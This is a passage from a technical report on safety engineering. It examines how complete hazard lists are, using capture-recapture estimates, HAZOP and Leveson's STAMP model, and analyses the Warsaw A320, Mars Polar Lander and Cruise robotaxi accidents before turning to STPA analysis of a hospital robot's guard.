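At the midpoint, the two contractors' lists had only 22 of 64 hazards in common, and the formula gives an estimate of about 20 more on neither list. Both contractors were professional teams with the same brief, but the auditor found no match between the one hazard that contractor 1 listed for the optional enhancements and the seven that contractor 2 listed. Contractor 1 may hardly have looked at the enhancements by then.

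By the end, the estimated total was less than one hazard above the number found. Caseley and colleagues call the results "very encouraging" and suggest that it may be reasonable to expect to find 85–86% of hazards early in a project. They think the improvement may reflect a maturing analysis, which is plausible. But the number of different hazards also fell, from 56 to 46, so the teams did more than add hazards they had missed. Merged entries, changes to the designs or a more generous second auditor could each explain part of the change.

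The comparison was useful whatever the true number of hazards was. At the end, 11 hazards were still on only one of the two lists, and the Ministry told the winning contractor about some of its potential omissions. The unmatched hazards could be quite ordinary, such as the paper's examples of excessive vibration, which only one contractor had listed, and inadequate ventilation, which only the other had.

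### Deciding whether two hazards match

An auditor comparing hazard lists has to judge whether two descriptions mean the same hazard. Caseley and colleagues sort the comparisons into four classes. These include pairs that differed only in wording, pairs that clearly had the same intent but not quite the same meaning, and hazards that had no counterpart. One pair of the second kind was "exposure to excessive noise" and "high audible noise level", where the latter could also cover noise that gives away a position to the enemy.

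The hardest entries to match were those that corresponded to several entries in the other log. One contractor wrote "human error" where the other had three entries, for a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications. An auditor could count that as one match or three, so the count depends partly on how finely each team divided its entries. In this report's terms, all four entries are closer to causes than to hazards, so the logs mixed the two.

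Such choices affect the estimate. If the second auditor had accepted 30 matches instead of 35, the lists would have contained 51 different hazards and the estimated total would have been about 55. The estimated number of hazards on neither list would have risen from roughly one to nearly four.

The contractors were also designing different equipment. A hazard that exists in only one design can't appear on both lists unless somebody makes a mistake. Suppose two designs share 40 hazards, each has another 10 of its own, and both teams find everything. Each list has 50 entries, 40 of them in common, so the formula gives a total of 62.5 hazards and an efficiency of 80%, although neither team has missed anything. Caseley and colleagues attribute some of the discrepancy in their tables to the design differences, which would make the teams look worse than they were.

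The contractors didn't always agree on how serious a matched hazard was. They gave the same severity to 23 of the 35, differed by one step on seven and by two steps on three, and for the remaining two, one contractor wrote "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Most of the differences had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials. Where there is no such explanation, a listed hazard can still go without a guard because somebody has rated it as harmless.

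### Why agreement makes a list look better than it is

The assumption that every hazard is equally easy to find does the most damage. Suppose a machine has 60 hazards. Forty are easy, and each team finds any one of them with probability 0.9. Twenty are hard, with a probability of 0.1. The teams work independently, so each can expect to find

$$N_1 = N_2 = 40 \times 0.9 + 20 \times 0.1 = 38$$

and the expected number in common is

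$$N_{12} = 40 \times 0.9^2 + 20 \times 0.1^2 = 32.6$$

The formula then gives an estimate of

$$\frac{38 \times 38}{32.6} \approx 44.3$$

On average, the teams together have found 43.4 different hazards and missed 16.6, nearly all of them hard to find, but they would conclude that they had missed only about one. Each team appears to find 86% of the hazards but actually finds 63%.

The mistake arises because both teams mostly catch the same easy hazards. The overlap shows how well they find those, and the formula applies the same success rate to the hard ones. If $\bar p$ is the average probability of finding a hazard and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that probability across hazards, with both teams alike, the estimate is approximately

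$$\hat N \approx \frac{N}{1 + \sigma^2/\bar p^{\,2}}$$

It equals the true total only if $\sigma^2$ is zero, and otherwise it is too low.

The contractors' final figures, an efficiency of 85–88% with about one hazard missing, are almost exactly what the imaginary machine would produce. The contractors may have found nearly every hazard, or they may have missed a quarter of them. The Ministry can't tell which from the overlap, because the figures would be the same in either case. Caseley and colleagues do warn that the result can be biased if some hazards are easier to find than others.

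Briand and colleagues could check estimates of this kind because they had inspection data from documents with a known number of defects. The models they tested generally underestimated the total, and they recommend an estimator that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. The models were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors, and a defence project rarely has even two independent hazard teams.

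Some hazards have zero probability of being found because the method doesn't cover them. If the imaginary machine had ten more hazards of this kind, its true total would rise to 70, but each team's list, the overlap and the estimate would stay the same. Two hospital teams that each filled in an FMEA by considering only failed parts would both leave out the patient who leans out of bed for her blanket. They could agree on every row, and the formula would then give an estimate of zero missing hazards.

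Giving the teams different methods helps with this. If one used FMEA and the other HAZOP, each team could easily find some hazards that the other would miss. The overlap between their lists might then be too small and the estimate too high, which is safer than an estimate that is too low.

### Comparing lists with other methods and with accidents

In the 1980s, the Finnish researcher Jouko Suokas tried several ways of measuring how complete hazard lists are. In *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis in the Chemical Industry* (Suokas, 1988), he complains that people often criticised safety analyses as incomplete without a sound basis for doing so, since hardly anybody had evaluated the methods scientifically. This lack of evaluation also weakens claims that the methods work well.

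*On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas's doctoral thesis, examined HAZOP and a method for analysing work tasks. To measure reliability, he had analysts study the same object in parallel. According to Caseley and colleagues, he defined reliability as the number of hazards one person or team identified, divided by the total number identified in the experiment. Reliability for HAZOP reached 100% in only one of three experiments. It fell as low as 50% when he also counted deviations (events that might lead to an accident) and "determining factors" (constant pitfalls in the workplace). That fits the earlier observation that dangerous states are easier to list than their causes, although Suokas may have drawn the line between them somewhat differently.

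Coverage compares a method with other methods. It is the number of hazards the method found, divided by the number in the experiment that fit its search pattern, meaning the kinds of things it is supposed to look for. HAZOP's coverage was 89%. Counting only hazards that fit the search pattern is fair to the method but can mislead somebody who wants to know what a list is missing. If all the methods together found 100 hazards and only 70 were of a kind that HAZOP looks for, 89% coverage would mean that HAZOP found about 62 of the 100.

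Validity drops that allowance and measures the share of hazards in accident reports that the method also identified. HAZOP identified 71% of them. This is the most relevant of the three measures for a guard, because accidents happen regardless of which hazards a method is suited to find. It is not a final score, because accidents may not have revealed every hazard even by the time a system goes out of service, as Caseley and colleagues note. They add that they know of no further published use of Suokas's measures in industry.

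A larger comparison gave a lower figure. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of disturbances and accidents from seven Finnish process plants and another 18 from a data bank. They judged which contributors to these events HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods would have identified in a plant-wide analysis. The overall validity was 55%. It was 66% for physical contributors, 49% for human contributors and 33% for management and information contributors.

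The people whose judgements produced these percentages already knew what had gone wrong, and the analyses they were judging had never been carried out. Hindsight could easily have made the contributors seem more obvious and the methods seem better. The figures also describe contributors rather than accidents, and many contributors are causes that a guard doesn't need to know about, so a guard wouldn't necessarily have failed in 45% of the accidents.

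Taylor and colleagues identified about 200 significant hazard sources in their desk analyses of the distillation unit. Checks during commissioning, when the company first tested and started the unit, revealed about 20 more that nobody could have identified from the diagrams. One was a set of drain cocks placed so that a jet of hot water would hit the lagging on another pipe and splash the operator. If the checks found all the remaining hazard sources, the desk analyses were about 90% complete. Taylor and colleagues wrote their report just after commissioning, and they say that only several years of operation would really show how well the analysis had worked.

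### The team or the method

Taylor and colleagues found many omissions that came from applying a method badly and many that the method itself made likely. Better training, more time and complete documents can reduce only the first kind.

One of the most serious problems at commissioning was that a single fault in the controller's output circuits could open the bottom valve of the distillation kettle at any time and release boiling methanol. The team had already recorded this problem in a more general form. But the action sheet was ambiguous and partial fixes made the matter look settled, so the company nearly started production without a proper solution.

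Process hazard analysis is the general name in the chemical industry for studies such as HAZOP. Baybutt (2003), in *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents*, gives ten reasons why such a study may miss an accident, and states that no method can identify every accident. He argues that the analysis only gives a team the opportunity to apply what its members know, so a failure mechanism that none of them has heard of will stay off the list. Teams also tend to dismiss accidents they have never experienced as not credible. Because they study a plant section by section, they have trouble seeing an accident whose contributors start in different sections.

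Baybutt is partly defending analysts against lawsuits, and he is right that an accident doesn't prove they were negligent. He calls process hazard analysis the best tool available but doesn't compare it with any other. He is sceptical of long checklists and mentions a 46-page one that would exhaust any team. Shorter ones seem to help. When Taylor and colleagues printed common causes on their HAZOP forms, they recorded 19 potential disturbances, compared with nine in an earlier analysis of equipment with a similar design. Some of the increase may have come from having done the earlier analysis.

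Practitioners reply more confidently that HAZOP works if people apply it to everything the plant does. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads such studies, says teams miss accident scenarios mainly because they skip start-up, shutdown and maintenance. By its account, 70–80% of major accidents happen during non-routine operation, yet more than 80% of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited have this gap. In its own trials, two equally expert teams studied the same unit, and each missed only 5% of the major scenarios the other found.

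If the teams were independent and every scenario was equally easy to find, together they would have missed only 0.25% of the major scenarios (0.05 × 0.05). But two groups of experts using the same method will tend to miss the same things, which weakens these trials and any other comparison between teams. The consultancy also sells HAZOPs, so its figures need support from other sources.

There is evidence for the claim about skipped operating modes. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operating companies for *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* and found that they varied in how they dealt with start-up, shutdown and maintenance. The researchers judged some companies' procedures deficient in this respect. At Grindsted, the team did its HAZOP before the operating procedures existed, and it overlooked many hazards in which somebody opened a valve by mistake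 or forgot to close it. A separate analysis of the operator's steps led to 23 changes to the plant. Taylor and colleagues conclude that engineers should combine methods if they want good coverage.

Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, also list operating modes among the remaining challenges for HAZOP and FMEA. The first item on their list, though, is the quality of human imagination in thinking up failures and the paths that lead to them. They call the two methods successful in the sense that both are recognized worldwide. That recognition shows that engineers use the methods, but it doesn't measure how many hazards the methods find.

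The practitioners' advice is good but limited. A plant that has never had a HAZOP of its start-up should get one before anyone debates theory. Such a study would probably have caught some of the contributors that Suokas and Pyy found hardest to identify, which included maintenance errors. They also included design errors and cases in which people misjudged the state of the process. An operator can misjudge that state during ordinary production, even when every valve and gauge is working, and Suokas and Pyy concluded that engineers needed new methods for that problem.

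## Accidents in which every component worked

When an operator misjudges the state of a plant whose valves and gauges all work, no part has failed, so a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) has no row for the event. Leveson designed the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which describes accidents as losses of control, with such cases in mind. If such accidents are common and hazard lists tend to omit them, the guards that engineers build from those lists will often not cover them, and more reliable parts won't prevent them.

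### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) illustrates the problem with an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. Its programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every setting as it was and sound an alarm. One day, the computer had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and froze the settings, so the cooling water stayed at a low rate. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

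Every component, including the software, had worked as specified. A more reliable computer would have frozen the settings too. The plant needed a rule that cooling water must be flowing whenever catalyst goes in, so the software would always have to open the water valve before adding catalyst. In STAMP, such a rule is a safety constraint, and accidents happen when the system's controllers don't enforce the constraints.

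A controller can be a program, a pilot or a plant manager. It sends commands to the process it controls through actuators, such as valves and motors, and gets feedback through sensors. Leveson takes four requirements for control from the cybernetician Ross Ashby: the controller must have a goal, be able to affect the process, be able to find out its state, and have a model of it. This process model may have only one or two variables, as in a thermostat, or a great many, as in air traffic control.

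Controllers choose their commands according to the process model, so a working controller can give a dangerous command if its model is wrong. Leveson writes that accidents, particularly those that arise from interactions, most often result from a mismatch between the model and the process. The model may be wrong from the start because the designers misunderstood the process, or it may become wrong later because feedback is missing, late or misleading. In the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the control panel showed that a valve had received power, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had moved.

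Two controllers can also have models that don't match. Leveson cites a study of the steel industry in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas where two parties were working on the same thing, although these were only a small share of all areas. On the hospital ward, the planner's model may still have the patient sitting when he has begun to stand, while the guard's model represents him only as an object in the scanner's zone.

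The model also covers the levels of control above the machine. Engineers impose constraints on the software, managers on the engineers, and regulators on the company, and each needs feedback from the level below. An analyst can therefore use the same theory to trace a badly timed valve command back to a budget or an inspection.

STAMP still accounts for broken parts, since controllers have to cope with those too. Leveson says in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that the approach extends the old assumptions about causes rather than discarding them. But it redefines risk to depend on how well the controls can enforce the constraints, instead of on the probability and severity of failures. That seems to describe the reactor better, but it is hard to turn into a number that a hospital could compare with Omron's figure of one dangerous failure in 670 years.

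The model's breadth also makes it hard to support with evidence. If an accident is by definition something that the controls didn't prevent, every accident will involve inadequate control, so describing a crash in STAMP's terms afterwards can't show that the model is right. The school's claims about hazard lists are narrower, so accidents can provide evidence against them.

### The argument in four steps

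Leveson's papers don't set out the case against guards built from hazard lists as a formal argument, but it can be put like this:

1. Hazard lists mainly record failures and deviations.
2. Many losses in software-heavy systems involve no failure.
3. These losses come from interactions between components and from false assumptions about the controlled process.
4. Guards derived from the lists therefore miss them.

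The last step doesn't follow from the other three, because a guard can protect against causes nobody listed. The reactor's relief valve presumably saved the vessel from bursting, although its safe state meant releasing the contents into the air.

An unforeseen interaction therefore defeats a guard only if the guard itself relies on incorrect information or nobody listed the dangerous state. The details of three accidents help show how often the second explanation is needed.

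### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died, one of the pilots and a passenger.

An A320 slows down on the runway with wheel brakes, thrust reversers on the engines, and ground spoilers, which are wing panels that destroy lift and so put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Reversers or ground spoilers that open in flight could cause a crash, so the aircraft's computers keep them locked until the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground.

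Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions. Let $C_L$ and $C_R$ mean that the shock absorbers on the left and right main legs are compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. Let $W_L$ and $W_R$ mean that the wheels on each side are turning at more than 72 knots. The locks then open as follows:

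$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{spoilers} &: (C_L \text{ and } C_R) \text{ or } (W_L \text{ and } W_R) \\
\text{reversers} &: C_L \text{ and } C_R
\end{aligned}
$$

The pilot had banked to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right leg touched down first, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The recorders registered the left leg on the ground nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. In the meantime, the pilot tried the wheel brakes, got no response and asked his colleague to help. The crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers. Both systems began to work once the left leg was down, and the wheel brakes did so about four seconds later. The commission gives two incompatible accounts of the condition that delayed the brakes. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

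The signals here were the load on the legs and the speed of the wheels. The trigger was not enough load or wheel speed on both sides, and the action was to keep the spoilers and reversers locked. The designers had assumed that an aircraft on the runway would soon press down on both legs or spin up the wheels on both sides. This one was moving fast enough that its wings still carried much of its weight, and there was water on the runway. In the computer's process model, the aircraft was still in the air. The pilots' model was also wrong, because the bounce on the right leg made them think both legs were down.

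A rough calculation suggests that the delay mattered. After the left leg touched down, the aircraft slowed from 154 to 72 knots over the remaining 1,275 metres, an average deceleration of about 1.92 m/s². If it had slowed at that rate from the first touch of the right leg, at 170 knots or 87.5 m/s, it would have needed

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{87.5^2}{2 \times 1.92} \approx 1{,}990 \text{ m}$$

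and would have stopped about 40 metres before the end of the runway. This is probably a little optimistic, since the crew didn't pull the reverser levers until about four seconds after the first touch.

The commission nevertheless gives the crew's decisions as the cause. The pilots had added 20 knots to their approach speed because of reported windshear, and the tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, above the limit of 10. They could still have abandoned the landing. The airline's manual allowed the extra speed and noted that touching down too fast could lengthen the rollout by about 25%, but it gave no method for calculating the actual landing distance at that speed. The tower had received outdated wind data, and three of the main tyres had worn treads. The embankment was only 90 metres beyond the end of the runway.

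Leveson distrusts this kind of single-cause finding. Her 2004 paper discusses a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A pilot had typed "R" for a radio beacon called Rozo, and the computer selected a different beacon. She gives seven explanations of the mistake, from a hurried crew to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases, and argues that the choice between them may reflect the investigator more than the accident. The Warsaw commission's report is more useful than the main cause it names would suggest, because it also records the other contributors, including the design of the lock.

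The lock is a guard in the strict sense, and it overrides a more complex controller, the two pilots. Its safe state keeps the spoilers and reversers closed, which is safe in the air but dangerous on a wet runway.

### Mars Polar Lander, 1999

NASA's Mars Polar Lander was due to touch down near the planet's south pole on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. According to NASA's *Entry, Descent And Landing*, the craft was to drop straight down on its engines at a constant speed until sensors in its footpads detected the surface. The engines would then shut off.

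Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* reports the investigators' findings that the sensors could produce a false signal when the legs unfolded, well before landing, and that the software accepted a signal as a touchdown if it lasted for two consecutive readings. The software was not supposed to act on the sensors until the lander was 40 metres above the ground. But it had probably stored the false signal, so it shut down the engines as soon as the lander reached that height.

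Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, puts the speed of impact at 22 m/s. Gravity on Mars is about 3.7 m/s², so the lander must have been descending at roughly

$$\sqrt{22^2 - 2 \times 3.7 \times 40} \approx 14 \text{ m/s}$$

when the engines stopped. The planned speed for the final drop was 2.4 m/s.

A signal from one leg was enough to shut down the lander's engines, whereas the A320 needed signals from both legs. If each leg had, for illustration, a 50% chance of producing a long enough false signal, the chance that at least one of the three would do so was $1 - 0.5^3$, or 87.5%. Requiring agreement between legs would have made a false touchdown signal less likely, but on rough ground the engines might have kept firing after touchdown.

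The signal was the reading from the legs, the trigger was two positive readings in a row, and the action was to cut the engines. The false assumption was that a stored touchdown signal meant the lander was on the ground. This explanation is probable but can't be confirmed from the lander's data, because the project saved money by not transmitting any during the descent. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) expresses "little doubt" about the explanation but doesn't rule out others.

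Leveson presents the loss as a case in which the individual components operated exactly as their designers had planned, but the review board states that the software did not behave as intended. Engineers knew about the false signals and, according to Dr. Dobb's, had required the software to ignore them. But the requirement didn't describe the signals, and the software's designers didn't deal with them properly. The software therefore failed to do what the engineers wanted, though it arguably met the requirements they wrote down for the programmers.

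The case also fits poorly with the first step of the argument, because the hazard had been listed. After NASA lost the lander's sister craft in September 1999, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) assembled more than 50 senior experts, who drew up a fault tree for the landing. It included a premature touchdown signal, which probably destroyed the lander. The experts had no concerns after the contractor, Lockheed Martin, described how it had designed and tested the software.

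A test might have corrected them, but nobody had tested the touchdown software with the lander in its flight configuration. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) adds that engineers didn't repeat the full leg-deployment test after correcting the wiring, and that no test plan required them to check that the software was immune to brief false signals.

Few people were available to notice problems. NASA wanted the lander for about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, an earlier mission that was itself cheap. Much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, a few worked 80, and many key technical areas each depended on one person. An outside panel estimated that the failed Mars missions were underfunded by about 30%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions*.

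STAMP can describe all of this by treating the experts as controllers whose model of the software was wrong, and who received a description of the software instead of a test that could have corrected the model. But the experts needed better evidence about an entry already on their hazard list, and a different method of listing hazards wouldn't necessarily have provided it.

The engine cut-off had the same four parts as a guard, but it wasn't strictly one, because it was a planned step in the landing and didn't override a more complex controller. The designers assumed that the engines could safely be off, which was true only on the ground.

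### San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it.

Cruise explained the manoeuvre in its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator. The car's collision-detection software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. After a side impact, the software was designed to move the car out of traffic where possible, because a car stopped in a lane can cause another crash.

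The signal was the sensor data about the impact, the trigger was a collision classified as a side impact, and the action was to pull over. The designers assumed that a car in this situation could move without hurting anyone. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to investigate, found that a camera on the left side showed the woman's lower legs until the car's final stop. The software detected them briefly but didn't track them.

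The hardware apparently worked in this case, but the classifier mistook the direction of the crash, which is a failure even if its specification allowed some errors. The case is better evidence for the third step of the argument than for the second, because even a correct side-impact classification would not have shown that nobody was under the car.

The human driver contributed to the accident by hitting the woman first and then driving away. Feedback from Cruise to its regulator was also flawed. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a report that left out the dragging. The omission didn't contribute to the woman's injuries, but it kept from the regulator the fact that showed the remaining cars needed a change. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay put after similar collisions.

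The pull-over wasn't a guard in the strict sense either, because it was part of the car's driving software and needed steering, a route and a gap at the kerb. Standing still would have been much simpler and, in this case, the right response, though it would be wrong for a car stopped on a railway crossing.

| Accident | Signal | Trigger | Action | False assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | Load on the landing gear, wheel speed | Too little of either on both sides | Keep spoilers and reversers locked | An aircraft on the runway soon loads both legs or spins the wheels on both sides |
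| Mars Polar Lander (probable) | Magnetic sensors in the legs | Two positive readings in a row | Cut the engines | A stored touchdown signal means the lander is on the ground |
| San Francisco | Sensor data about the impact | Collision classified as a side impact | Pull over | The car can move without hurting anyone |

### Whether the lists record only failures

The first step is too strong if it means the older methods can record only failures. The HAZOP table for the hospital robot included a patient leaning towards an arm that was working properly. Leveson herself calls HAZOP very powerful in the 2026 paper and says it covers deviations as well as failures. Fault trees can include software and people, as the one for the Mars lander did.

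After the loss, engineers using a fault tree also found a second mistake in the lander's software. The lander was supposed to switch to a backup radio receiver if it received nothing from Earth for a set time. After landing, the software started counting that time only once a command had arrived. If the receiver in use had broken during the descent, no command could arrive and the lander would never switch. Design and code reviews had missed this, and so had the tests, which always included a command sent after landing.

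Leveson replies that many fault trees contain a box marked "Software Fails", which she considers useless and misleading. She argues that software is a design without a physical form, and that it makes little sense to say a design has failed. She is right that such a box ends the analysis where it should begin, but an analyst can avoid the problem by naming the behavior instead, as in "software cuts the engines above the ground". Studies that compare the methods could show how often analysts do this.

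A more serious limitation is that a fault tree covers only the accident at the top of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that each leg of an aircraft falsely registers as compressed in one flight in 100,000, and that each leg is dangerously slow to compress in one landing in 1,000. If the legs are independent, the designer of a lock that looks only at compression has this choice:

| The lock opens when | Opens in flight | Stays shut too long on the runway |
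|---|---|---|
| Either leg is compressed | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Both legs are compressed | 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻³ |

An analyst who draws only the tree for "reversers open in flight" will recommend waiting for both legs, because that looks 200,000 times safer. The same change makes a late opening on the runway 2,000 times more likely, but she would see this only if she drew a second tree that included the guard's own delay as a cause of the accident. She needs both trees to judge whether waiting for both legs is still the better choice. It may be, because an aircraft can usually stop without reversers but may not survive one that opens in flight.

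### What counts as a failure

Many safety engineers would reject the second step because, they would say, something did fail in all these accidents. IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, covers systematic failures as well as random hardware failures. A systematic failure follows predictably from a cause such as a mistake in the specification, and engineers can remove it only by changing the design, the procedures or the documents. The frozen cooling water at the English reactor was a systematic failure by that definition, and "nothing failed" is true only in Leveson's narrower sense of "failed".

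The objection is correct about how the standard defines the word, and the standard also prescribes reviews, tests and other measures against such mistakes. But the broader definition doesn't make the mistakes easier to find. An engineer can look up how often a relay sticks, but not how often a specification omits a patient who leans on the robot.

The car industry has in effect accepted Leveson's distinction. It has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for dangers that arise when a car's functions are inadequate for the situation even though nothing is faulty. The second step therefore holds if it says that many losses involve no *broken* part, though how many is a separate question.

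Leveson writes in 2026 that interactions among components working as designed are increasing in number and importance as a cause of accidents, but she gives no count. She also writes that most software-related losses today result from errors in the requirements, and cites work from the early 1990s by Robyn Lutz, a software engineer at JPL. Lutz examined 387 software errors that engineers had found while integrating and testing two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. The errors that could have endangered the spacecraft arose most often from gaps between the written requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the system.

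Lutz's counts are good evidence that dangerous software errors often begin before anybody writes code. But they can't show what share of accidents happen without a component failure, because they cover errors that testing caught in two space probes, launched in 1977 and 1989, rather than causes of losses. They also leave out errors that engineers corrected before integration, and a larger share of those could well have been simple coding mistakes.

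Properly counting the accidents in which every component worked would require a large set of accidents and a rule for deciding when a part had failed. The rule would be hard to write, since two careful readers could disagree about whether a part failed in the Mars lander accident. Leveson mentions that investigators attribute 70–80% of accidents to operator error, and she considers this figure largely a product of how they define error. Critics could likewise object that any figure for accidents without failures depends on how failure is defined.

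### Whether false assumptions explain the losses

After an accident, it is easy to say that the designers falsely assumed the opposite of what happened, even if they never considered the matter. More ordinary factors also contributed to these accidents. The Warsaw crew landed too fast with a strong tailwind, and the Mars engineers left out a test.

Some assumptions, though, were recorded while they were still true and later became false. In 2014, a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, while operators were warming it with ethylbenzene to restart it after maintenance. The original tests had shown that this liquid did not react with the catalyst. According to Leveson, who draws on the Dutch Safety Board's investigation, the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. Similar incidents had occurred at other Shell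 sites without an explosion, but the operators and designers still believed that a runaway reaction was impossible.

Moerdijk also had a guard in the strict sense. The plant burned off waste gas in a flare, and liquid must not get into the flare system. The guard's signal was the liquid level in a separation vessel, its trigger was a maximum level, and its action was to close the outlet automatically. When the liquid rose too high, the guard closed the outlet as intended. But the unexpected reaction was producing gas, which now had no way out. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded. The pressure wave and burning catalyst pellets hit two people working opposite the unit.

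The guard's safe state, with the outlet closed, was safe as long as the reactor wasn't producing much gas. The assumption that it wouldn't depended on a laboratory result for a catalyst the plant no longer used. A reliability calculation for the level sensor and the valve would not have revealed the problem. An engineer who asked when closing the outlet might be dangerous would have had a reasonable chance of finding it, even without knowing about the catalyst.

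The third step is therefore fairly well supported, if false assumptions are treated as one contributor among several. At Moerdijk, the instructions for the restart were also incomplete, because the operators who wrote them lacked the necessary experience and no safety expert had reviewed them. The sensors missed local hot spots, and the operators had no display of how quickly the temperature was rising.

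### Missed accidents and accidents that guards help to cause

The guards at Warsaw and Moerdijk acted on the hazards they were built for, which were spoilers and reversers open in flight at Warsaw and liquid in the flare at Moerdijk. The hazard lists had presumably been right about both, but the guards' action then contributed to a different accident. The conclusion that guards built from hazard lists miss such accidents therefore doesn't describe these cases very well. In the earlier sum of remaining harm, $R = L + U + G$, the harm here belongs mostly to $G$, the harm the guard causes, rather than $U$, the harm from unlisted hazards that it doesn't stop.

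These cases are a biased sample, however, because Leveson's school and its critics discuss them for the harm that an automatic action added. When a relief valve or a scanner stops an interaction that nobody foresaw, there may be no accident and usually no public report. If a hospital's scanner has stopped the robot 1,000 times for reasons that no analyst listed, the hospital has good reason to keep the scanner. The accidents show that guards can fail in this way, but not how many such failures occur for each accident that guards prevent.

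It is more defensible to conclude that a guard gives little protection against an interaction that makes an assumption behind its design false, though it may still protect people against many others. This narrower claim is still enough to require an analysis of the guard as well as the machine.

### Relying too much on protection

Leveson doesn't want engineers to remove their interlocks. One of her examples of a safety constraint in 2004 is that the power must never be on when an access door is open, which is what an ordinary door interlock enforces. She criticises the Moerdijk plant partly because its control system didn't automatically stop the process when temperature and pressure became unsafe, or automatically reopen the gas outlet.

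She objects to depending too heavily on such devices. In the 2026 paper, she sorts the causes of accidents into the events themselves, the conditions that led to them, and the systemic factors behind those conditions. Overreliance on redundancy or protection systems is one of the systemic factors, along with complacency, production pressure and poor maintenance. The pesticide plant at Bhopal in India, where a gas leak in 1984 caused the worst industrial accident in history, had many layers of protection, but poor maintenance, design flaws and economic pressure had weakened them, and the refrigeration was off.

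Extra protection can also introduce faults. Leveson describes a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, so that one could compensate for errors in the other. All the software problems in flight tests came from the system that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly. This is a single project, and many redundant systems work well, but it shows why another guard, with another set of conditions, isn't automatically an improvement.

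After the Warsaw accident, the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw recommended that Airbus study a way for crews to use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency even when the computer's conditions were not met. An override would probably have helped the Warsaw crew, who were on the runway and needed to stop. But it would also let a crew deploy the reversers in the air by mistake, and the Warsaw pilots had been wrong about whether both landing gear legs were on the ground. To decide whether to add the override, designers would need to work out when it is dangerous to allow the spoilers and reversers to deploy and when it is dangerous to block them.

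## Analysing a guard as a controller with STPA

Engineers who use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examine each command a controller can give to find when giving or withholding it is dangerous. A guard also gives commands, so they can analyse it in the same way as a planner or a pilot. Berger (2024) explains in *STPA Guide*, a manual from the Finnish research institute VTT, that analysts normally disregard existing safeguards because these may not work in the worst case. But they can also use STPA to examine the safeguards, particularly those that act by giving commands.

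Leveson and Thomas divide the method into four steps. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, identifies the unsafe control actions, and works out how each could occur. The hospital robot's guard is simple enough to analyse using all four steps.

### Losses and hazards

Suppose the hospital names two unacceptable losses: injury to a person, and treatment that arrives too late. The analyst then lists the states of the robot that would lead to one of them in the worst surroundings:

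- H1: The robot is about to hit a person, or is pressing against one.
- H2: The robot blocks a route that people need in an emergency.
- H3: The robot stops supporting a person who is leaning on it.
- H4: Hot or harmful contents leave the tray or the gripper.
- H5: The robot holds up a delivery for longer than the patient can wait.

Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards at this level. A hazard shouldn't mention a component or contain the word "unsafe", which doesn't specify the danger. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the robot must not block a route that people need in an emergency". They also allow for constraints that apply once a hazard has occurred. For example, if the robot is already blocking an exit, somebody must be able to clear the exit quickly.

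The choice of hazards largely determines whether an analyst can classify a stop as unsafe. Berger's worked example is an autonomous machine that carries goods around an industrial site at 20 to 30 km/h. Its three hazards are moving when people are nearby, moving when objects are in the way, and leaving the permitted area. An unsafe control action has to lead to a listed hazard, so an analyst using only these three would have little basis for calling a stop unsafe. The method allows her to add a hazard, but she would first have to notice the problem. The hospital's list includes H2, H3 and H5 so that a stop can be classified as unsafe.

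Berger's example also leaves out the machine's own safety functions, to keep the case small. The safety sensors detect a person at up to 4 metres, but the machine needs about 15 metres to stop from full speed on dry asphalt. Berger assumes the machine can stop within the distance it observes, presumably with the help of its other sensors, and anyone analysing the guard would have to check that assumption.

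### The control structure

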